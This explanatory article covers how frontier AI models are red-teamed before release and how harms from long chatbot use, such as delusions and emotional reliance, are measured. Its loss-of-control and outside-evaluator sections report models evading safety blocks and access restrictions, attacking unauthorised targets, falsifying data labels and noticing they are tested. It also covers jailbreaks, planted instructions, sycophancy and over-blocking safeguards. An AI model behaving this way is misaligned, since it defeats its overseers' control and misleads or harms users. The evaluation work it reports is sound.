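# What frontier AI models are tested for before release, and how harms from prolonged chatbot use are assessed

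## What is pre-deployment red-teaming, and what is a long-term interaction harm?

Pre-deployment red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model behave harmfully before its release, so that its developer can fix the failures this reveals. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Red-teaming matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which include the language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Testers work through a list of hazard categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

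A long-term interaction harm is harm to a chatbot's user that builds up over many messages, sessions or weeks and need not be visible in any single reply. A person may grow surer of a false belief, sleep less or stop seeing friends while each message looks acceptable. Morrin (2026) writes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a minority of users seem to drift this way over days or weeks, and that most safety tests score only the end of a short, scripted dialogue.

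### From a trained model to a public one

A developer usually trains a model on large amounts of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers, and then has its own staff test it. The process varies between companies, and the stages overlap. OpenAI calls its structured pre-release tests "offline evaluations". Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that staff choose the test cases because the model is likely to fail them, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the scores are poor, the developer may train the model further and test it again.

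Some developers also give access to a near-final version to outside testers, such as hired specialists, independent laboratories or government institutes. Managers then decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. For a few hazards, they base that decision on a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability at which safeguards are required.

Developers publish a system card with the model, a document that reports its safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a short example. Its main table scores two versions of the model on thirteen categories of disallowed content, from extremism to emotional reliance. The score, "not_unsafe", reflects how often the model avoided output that OpenAI's policy forbids. Tests and reports can also come after a model's release. OpenAI put the updated model into ChatGPT on October 3, 2025 and published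 the addendum on October 27. Two of the thirteen tests, for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania, did not exist when the older version was released in August, so OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards.

Developers often release a new model to a limited group and widen access in stages, so that early failures affect fewer people. They then monitor its use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect cause for concern. Monitoring can also involve outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside partners data on how consumers had used Claude during April and May, after reviewing every output itself.

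Some outside work on psychological harm also happens after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, privileged access for a large evaluation it published in August 2026, but the 77 model variants it tested were already on the market.

### Three activities under one name

In manual red-teaming, people hold hostile or role-played conversations with the model to find ways to make it fail. In automated red-teaming, another model writes the attacks. With a fixed test set, the tester sends every model the same prepared prompts and compares the scores. Strictly, "red-teaming" covers only the first two methods, but people often use the word for all three.

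According to Morrin, fixed prompts make a test reproducible, but once developers train models on those prompts, a good score may mean only that the model has learned the test. Human testers avoid that problem but require a lot of labour. Anthropic has built two automated tools to reduce that labour, Petri for discovering ways a model fails and Bloom for measuring them. A red-teamer who gets one dangerous answer out of a model has shown that the failure is possible, and a fixed test set gives a failure rate on that set, but neither gives the failure rate among real users.

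### One conversation, tested three ways

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation, which ends when the user opens a new chat. *Memory across sessions* is whatever the product carries from old chats into new ones, such as stored notes about the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrow form of this memory called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from the general memory that personalises the product.

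A *grader* is a person or model that scores replies against a written policy or rubric. Human graders are slow and do not always agree. For example, the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. Model graders are fast, but someone has to choose which model to use. For MentalHealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2026, specialists wrote the scoring criteria and an OpenAI model applied them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that one company therefore designed the test, chose the grader and published the results.

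Suppose that a man named Sam believes his basil grows faster when he plays it jazz.

In a *single-exchange test*, the tester sends the model one message, in which Sam mentions the jazz and wonders whether to buy a speaker for the greenhouse. The model replies once, and the grader checks, for example, whether the reply mentions that light and water are more likely explanations.

In a *replay test*, the tested model receives an existing conversation and writes only the next reply, which is all the grader scores. For example, the tester prepares thirty turns in which Sam has talked about his basil every evening for a week, and the chatbot has gone from polite interest to telling him he may have found something botanists missed. In the last message, Sam says he will water less and rely on the music. The test shows whether a long, flattering history leads this model to respond in the same way,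 but not whether the model would have written such a history itself.

In a *simulated-user test*, the tester instructs a second model to play Sam, proud of his discovery and touchy about doubt. The conversation can now branch depending on how the tested model replies. If it raises an objection, the simulated Sam may argue or change the subject; if it agrees, he may start talking about his tomatoes. The grader reads the whole conversation and can note the turn at which the tested model first gave in to Sam. The test's weakness is that Sam's behavior is only one model's guess at how such a man would act.

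Real tests do not always fit a single category. Psychosis-bench, which Morrin describes, uses scenarios of twelve turns and keeps the tested model's own earlier replies in the conversation, which a pure replay does not. A reader cannot tell from the label "multi-turn" alone whether the user's side was scripted or simulated live. Anthropic, for example, uses the label for evaluations that check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. A conversation of any length is still one session unless the tester adds memory or links several chats.

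### Four problems that often run together

A chatbot fails to respond to a crisis when it does not recognise a user's signs of suicidal intent or another emergency, or does not direct the user towards help. One bad reply is enough for this to happen, but the signs can also be far apart. OpenAI notes that a request may look ordinary without the context of earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation.

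A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. A chatbot reinforces a delusion by confirming it or adding detail. Emotional reliance is unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot, especially when it weakens human relationships. It can develop even when every reply is kind and accurate.

A chatbot can do passably on one of these and badly on another. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as her therapist. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it suggested professional support and a crisis line. A grader with a simple checklist might have passed that reply. Her mother believes that the chatbot's constant availability kept her from confiding in her friends, her parents or her human therapist. If her mother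 is right, the harm came through reliance on the chatbot, but nobody could confirm that from the chat log alone.

The problems also occur together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them. All participants had seen a chatbot profess romantic love or strong friendship, and all had seen one misrepresent its own sentience or abilities. Conversations with these behaviors ran about twice as long as those without. This is a correlation among people who already reported harm, and the behaviors may prolong conversations or may just have more chances to occur in long ones.

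Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of accuracy or the user's interest. It is a possible cause of the harms above rather than one of them. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* traces it to training, in which human raters score single responses and reward agreeable ones, but never see the effect of a hundred agreeable responses in a row. Evidence from real use is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", which includes emphatic validation of a user's persecution story or grandiose self-image. Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more disempowerment potential.

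A model's tendency to agree with users is most convincing as a cause of delusions, where agreement is nearly all of the harm. It is a plausible cause of reliance, since people like being agreed with. It explains missed crises less well, because a model can overlook an indirect sign of danger without flattering the user.

### What the model says and what happens to the person

A *behaviour measure* scores what the model says, such as the share of replies that confirm a false belief. An *outcome measure* records what happens to the person, such as whether they slept, how certain they feel, or whether they ended up in hospital. All three test formats produce behaviour measures, because no real person reads the replies in any of them.

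Morrin argues that analysing text cannot close the gap between the two. Two users can write similar sentences in very different states of mind, and in psychiatry the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. He wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would still consider counterevidence and how much they want to keep chatting, and then to track their sleep and behaviour.

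Outcome measures also have limitations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people describing a user. Delusions appear in 55% of the reports, loss of sleep in 16% and compulsive use in 13%. These percentages cover only people who came forward, so they don't show how common the harms are among users in general. The findings also depend on who is reporting. Loss of insight appears in 60% of the second-hand reports but only 22% of the first-hand ones, perhaps because it is hard to notice in oneself.

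Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations, but adds that such links alone do not show that the chatbot caused the deaths.

Companies also publish usage figures, which belong to neither type. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teenage use found that fewer than 2% of teenagers stay on ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. This figure measures time spent, not what the chatbot told those teenagers or how they are doing.

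### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often three kinds of warning sign appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Warning sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk (for users, explicit indicators of potential planning or intent; for messages, explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
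| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT has so many users that even small percentages represent large numbers of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimated that, of about 800 million weekly users, 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. Using a figure of 900 million users, NPR put the number with signs of suicidal planning at over 1.35 million.

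These numbers are counts of signs in text, not rates of illness. Someone with psychosis who asks ChatGPT only for recipes isn't counted, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 100 people in a million have a condition and a test wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy people, it flags about 1,000 healthy people, compared with at most 100 real cases. The estimates also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, since a person may already be in distress before using it and may even be better off afterward. The three groups overlap, so adding them together counts some people more than once.

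Such figures depend heavily on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a single classifier to a single set of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) reports that 0.21% of them concerned mental health when the definition required a real person seeking help, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. Sharma and colleagues found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but this figure cannot be used to check OpenAI's numbers because it measures something different and counts conversations instead of users.

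OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, but does not appear to have replaced them. NPR was still using the suicide figure in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the benchmark's conversations, but according to Diario TI, OpenAI cautions that the mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT.

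## Which hazard categories are tested, and by whom?

Developers test models for two kinds of danger before release. *Threshold tests* check whether a model has abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a pathogen. A model that reaches a capability threshold needs extra safeguards. *Content tests* measure how often a model gives replies that the developer's policy forbids, such as praise for a terrorist group or encouragement to self-harm, and the developer reports the result as a score. OpenAI writes that a model's behaviour has to meet its "safety bar", but it publishes no pass mark.

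Testers also push the model harder in threshold tests than in content tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update of ChatGPT, the company runs content tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. It runs threshold tests at the highest setting to find the limit of what the model can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both kinds of test in detail. OpenAI published it on September 3, 2026, together with the model, its most capable so far. The card mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table below lists the main tests. In the last column, the entries on forbidden content and mental health come from the August card.

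| Hazard | How OpenAI tests for it | Outside testers before release | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Questions about laboratory work; predictions of experimental results | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Filters on replies; access to riskier help only for vetted researchers |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws, sometimes in long runs without help | Irregular, a security laboratory | Tighter security inside OpenAI, monitoring, staged access |
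| Automated AI research | Debugging and model-training tasks | None reported | Safeguards at the High level, which Astra did not reach |
| Loss of control | Simulated work in which the model could break a rule | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Limits on use by OpenAI's own staff; monitoring |
| Jailbreaks and planted instructions | Fixed attacks, and attackers that adapt | Four unnamed firms; Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Fixes and retesting |
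| Forbidden content, adults | Replay tests built on difficult real cases | None reported | An extra filter, or release with the score published |
| Forbidden content, under 18 | Difficult cases, with protections for teenagers switched on | None reported | A published score |
| Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | Simulated-user tests | None reported | Monitoring after release |

### Thresholds for mass harm

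OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means a model doing the work of AI researchers. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without a human. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, Critical in cyberattacks and below High in self-improvement.

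The biology rating draws on four question sets about laboratory work. OpenAI gives each set an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores. For example, the threshold for the set of 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78% on that set.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after an adjustment. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, so a raw score can understate a model's ability. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory skill, with a threshold of 80%, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%. The difference is 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully and may or may not have been able to answer.

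OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary. It suspects two of the four question sets are now too easy to be informative, and accepts that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

OpenAI now tests for Critical ability in biology with four prediction tasks. Three of them rely on unpublished experiments, so the model cannot have read the results. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. These thresholds have a weaker basis than the ones for High because OpenAI had no comparable expert scores to use. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and for the three newer tasks it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It is also retiring an older test, partly because some interim versions of the model had found a clue to the answers. The name of a setting in the test software included "single_true", which revealed that only one option was correct.

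The cyber rating had larger consequences. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard tools and a goal, then watched without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

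Irregular's results were a little less alarming. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, which may explain why their results differed. OpenAI adopted the more cautious reading and rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI applied some of the resulting safeguards before anyone outside the company could use Astra. It encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass a set of behaviour tests before staff could use it widely. It paused internal projects that did not comply. For the public release, it added automatic monitors that can interrupt a conversation and limited the most sensitive cyber abilities to vetted users. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed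 these measures and made a recommendation, but it was OpenAI's leadership that decided they were sufficient.

Safeguards like these can also get in the way of ordinary users' harmless requests, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-5.6. It estimated that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and it gave users a button to retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

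To test for self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from the company's own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI counts as below its threshold for High.

Other developers choose different categories. The version of Anthropic's policy in force for most of 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. This category covers a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. It is the threshold category closest to harm from prolonged chatbot use, but it concerns severe harm on a large scale, so a chatbot that slowly isolates one lonely user would not reach the threshold.

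### Loss of control

Loss of control means a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. OpenAI does not rate this danger as High or Critical but tests for it at length, and poor results could have delayed internal use of Astra.

Most of these tests give the model a task and a tempting way to cheat. In one, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the models ran into a warning or an access restriction during office work, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A third test offered an easy but unauthorised target next to a nearly impossible hacking task. Sol attacked the unauthorised target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

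OpenAI also measures whether a monitor could catch a misbehaving model by reading its written reasoning. Catching misbehavior this way became harder with Astra. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it does not specify the limit. Loss of control therefore falls between the two kinds of testing, because the results can have serious consequences but outsiders cannot tell which result would lead to which consequence.

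### Content that breaks the rules

OpenAI's content tests are replay tests modelled on difficult cases from real use. The company switches off its separate filters during these tests to measure the model itself.

The August card lists eight categories for adults, and Astra's card probably uses the same ones. The table shows the share of acceptable replies from the model ChatGPT used from June to August and from the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it.

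| Category | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 |

Some of these differences may mean very little. Across the six models that OpenAI compares, the extremism score is always 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which is what 48, 49 or 50 acceptable replies out of 53 would give. If the test has 53 conversations, the fall from June to August is a difference of two replies. OpenAI does not count it as statistically significant.

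It does treat the drops in the gore and sexual content scores as real. For sexual content, it added a filter to keep graphic erotic material from users. For gore, it mentions extra restrictions only for users it believes to be under 18. The model was released despite both lower scores.

Since October 2025 OpenAI has dropped emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania from this main list. The August card includes adult tests for these two problems only among its simulated-user tests. OpenAI also changes its policies, graders and test cases over time, and warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

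The closest thing to a common list comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, has twelve hazards:

- violent crimes
- nonviolent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as biological or chemical ones
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- sexual content
- violations of privacy
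- defamation
- violations of intellectual property
- specialised advice, for example on medical or legal questions

MLCommons has categories for privacy, defamation and intellectual property, which have no counterpart among OpenAI's eight. It treats weapons as another kind of forbidden content and sets no threshold for them. Its benchmark sends the model single messages and has no category for delusions or emotional reliance.

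### Users under 18

OpenAI first published separate tests for teenagers in the August card, and Astra's card repeats them. They cover six categories: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm and gore. OpenAI's rules are stricter for teenagers than for adults in several of these areas. With a teenager, for instance, the model should not take part in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

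Eating disorders have been the weakest category. The June model scored 0.635 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, compared with 0.987 for Sol on self-harm. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models on these tests. A rise of 17 percentage points makes that surprising, and suggests that the test set is small or that OpenAI worded the sentence loosely. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and activities.

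OpenAI tested Astra with its protections for teenagers in place, but it runs the adult tests without its separate filters. The teenage version could therefore score higher on self-harm than the adult version for reasons unrelated to the underlying model.

### Actions, images and jailbreaks

Astra can use a computer, so OpenAI also runs agentic tests, in which the grader checks what the model did as well as its final message. Otherwise a model could help set up a fraud and still pass by ending with a harmless sentence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, gives fraud and planning a violent attack as examples of agentic requests. Other tests combine text with images. OpenAI also separately tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger.

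A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cyberattacks, but not self-harm. Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks in the high-risk biology group, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had the attacks written to beat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

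A second set of tests uses attackers that read each reply and change their approach. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series, which is a much harder standard than a high average. If a model resisted 99% of attacks and each attempt were independent, its chance of resisting 100 in a row would be about 37% (0.99^100).

The same effect appears in Gray Swan's results on planted instructions, such as hidden text on a web page with instructions to leak data. Gray Swan estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against Sol.

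### Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI introduced simulated-user tests for these three problems shortly before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Astra's card still includes the tests but moves them from the section on forbidden content to the section on health. The score is the share of all the model's replies that follow OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

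OpenAI released its August update despite a worse result in the simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model online, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

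This decision may have been reasonable, since a problem that shows up in deliberately difficult conversations might be very rare in practice. But OpenAI's explanation gave no figures for the online trial, the more reassuring half of the evidence, so readers have to trust the company's account of it. OpenAI has less discretion when a model receives a threshold rating. Once it had rated Astra Critical in cyberattacks, its own policy required safeguards even for use inside the company.

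On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about *dots*, agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations. A dot can follow up with its user by text message, email or Slack, and people could plausibly become attached to an agent that contacts them this way. OpenAI describes additional tests of whether dots follow planted instructions, overstep their permissions or try to evade monitoring. For mental health and emotional reliance, the card includes only the results for Astra itself, from conversations with a simulated user.

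### What outside evaluators look at

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested mainly for loss of control. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated all of Astra's tools, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

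Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran six sets of scenarios. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo puts little weight on low figures like Astra's. It had only three days for testing, and at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples.

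SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology and its refusals. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name, looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI had given them more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

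The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI does not list it among Astra's outside evaluators. Before the earlier launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI calls this limited release a preview and does not say which agency was involved.

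None of the outside tests that OpenAI describes for Astra covers delusions, emotional reliance or a user's suicide risk. Transluce evaluated psychological harm only after release. Short testing periods are one obstacle to evaluating these harms before release. In three days, testers can run thousands of simulated conversations, but they can't find out how a person is doing after a month of real ones. For now, OpenAI writes the policy on these harms, runs the tests before release and decides what to do about a low score.

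## How does a hazard get onto the list?

Developers write their own rules for which hazards get a capability threshold and which get only a published score. The most explicit rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy. OpenAI sets thresholds and requires safeguards for a hazard only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It drew these five criteria partly from a similar policy at Meta.

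OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but described the human toll less precisely, as severe harm or death for "many individuals".

OpenAI is now revising the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on August 18, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, gives that break-in and Astra's hacking ability as the reasons for new safeguards. The changes it describes concern monitoring, security and keeping models under control, but not psychological harm.

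OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version, and the 2025 criteria remained in place afterward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

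### The five criteria applied to two hazards

The table applies OpenAI's wording to biological weapons, a hazard OpenAI tracks, and to emotional reliance, which it does not track. The verdicts on emotional reliance are an interpretation, because the framework does not assess it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Help with a biological weapon | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the model's ability to severe harm | Yes. The model coaches a novice through making a known pathogen | Yes for one person. For thousands, only by adding up many users |
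| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly. Exam questions and laboratory tasks stand in for an attack | Partly. Tests score replies, not what happens to people |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the bar for severe harm | Yes | Possible, but nobody knows |
| Net new | An outcome that tools from around 2021 could not produce at the same scale or cost, or for the same people | Yes, for novices | Arguable |
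| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Yes | Mostly no |

Slow harms could count as severe under OpenAI's wording, which does not require the thousands of deaths or injuries to come from a single event. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still holds among its billion weekly users, about 1.5 million people show such signs. If reliance gravely injured one in 500 of them, 3,000 people would be injured, enough to count as severe.

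The real fraction may be far smaller. Besides the seven suicides mentioned earlier, Digital Trends cites one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations. Such links do not establish that the conversations caused the harm. OpenAI requires only a plausible scenario, not proof, to put biological weapons on its list, although it could reasonably call severe harm from reliance unproven.

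Being hard to measure has become a weaker reason to exclude a hazard since April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI published its test results for emotional reliance. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models for delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, by replaying 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. GPT-4o showed these behaviours at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The test can therefore distinguish between models, although its grader was only 77.9% accurate against human labels.

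None of this shows how closely the scores correspond to injury among users. Tests of virology knowledge have a similar limitation, since nobody can check their scores against real attacks.

OpenAI's testing method is also, less obviously, a poor fit for emotional reliance. The framework's tests are meant to estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of a model, so OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses. Emotional reliance usually involves no attacker. Testers need to know how the finished product behaves with a lonely person who just wants to talk, and they would learn little about that from a version without its safety training. OpenAI could still adapt the framework, because it already covers some tendencies as well as abilities. One example is "sandbagging", when a model behaves differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

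Whether emotional reliance is net new depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. People grew attached to companion apps before 2021, and other technology could already do psychological damage. Help Net Security describes a 14-year-old in London who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of content about depression and self-harm on social media. A coroner ruled in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of person. Biological weapons qualify on this reading, even though governments made them long before language models existed. A cheap chatbot that hundreds of millions of people can confide in at any hour might qualify too.

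OpenAI's case is strongest on the last criterion. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, but a developer can change a chatbot within days or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A harm that builds slowly also gives the developer time to respond.

That argument depends on someone noticing the harm. Help Net Security points out that the people affected often cannot report it while it is happening, and that current benchmarks do not measure effects over time. Changing or shutting down a companion app to address the harm can also hurt users, some of whom describe grief like that of losing a person.

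OpenAI has been more flexible about AI self-improvement, which is also difficult to observe. It tracks this hazard partly because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could be "hard-to-track" and its consequences hard to predict. The difficulty of observing self-improvement is therefore part of the reason for preparing early, whereas the same difficulty would count against adding emotional reliance to the list.

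OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. It commits to studying these hazards, developing ways to measure them and sharing summaries where feasible. OpenAI includes nuclear weapons on this list because, it says, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It does not include emotional reliance on either list.

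### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion had been a tracked category since 2023. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and did not move it to the Research Categories. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they failed to meet. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, including bans on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It said it would also rely on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised that document in October 2026 around five values, including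 human agency and care, and acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect it. Unlike crossing a threshold, falling short of the Model Spec does not trigger required safeguards.

Outside experts disagreed about the decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI who found it reasonable. He considered persuasion difficult to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

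Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy organisations, objected that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were coming close to posing them.

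Radsch's objection comes closest to the harms of prolonged use, but keeping the persuasion category might not have helped a user who was becoming isolated. The debate over persuasion was mostly about elections and propaganda, and a chatbot can foster dependence without changing anyone's opinion. OpenAI's note on persuasion did say, though, that the company would continue to study emotional well-being.

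### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government institutes

Anthropic has no comparable checklist. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and is "not designed to be comprehensive". Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets thresholds at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Its list includes harmful manipulation, which shows that a developer can list a social harm even if it is difficult to measure.

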